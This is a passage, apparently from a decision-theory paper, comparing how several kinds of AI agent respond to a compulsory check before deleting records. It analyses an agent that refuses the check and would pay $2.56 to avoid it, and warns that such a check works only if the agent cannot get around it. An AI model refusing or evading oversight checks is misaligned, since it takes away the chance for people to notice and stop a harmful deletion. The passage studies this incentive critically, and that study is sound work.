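So the refusal prevents people from getting the full benefit of the cautious agent's caution, though it does not make the agent more reckless than an ordinary one. If an operator makes the check compulsory, the agent that replans will archive after a warning, and the chance of destroying needed records will fall to 0.02. The chance will remain 0.1 for the expected utility maximizer that values every dollar equally and for the risk-avoidant agent that chose its policy in advance, because both will still delete after a warning.

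The refusal is still worrying for two reasons. First, the calculation assumes the agent's utilities and credences are right. If its developers have set the cost of a mistake too low, asking the user gives a person the chance to notice the planned deletion and stop it, a benefit the agent's calculation leaves out. Second, a compulsory check works only if the agent cannot get around it, and this agent would give up $2.56 to avoid it. A CARA agent with accurate credences would have no such incentive, because it would pay to run the check.
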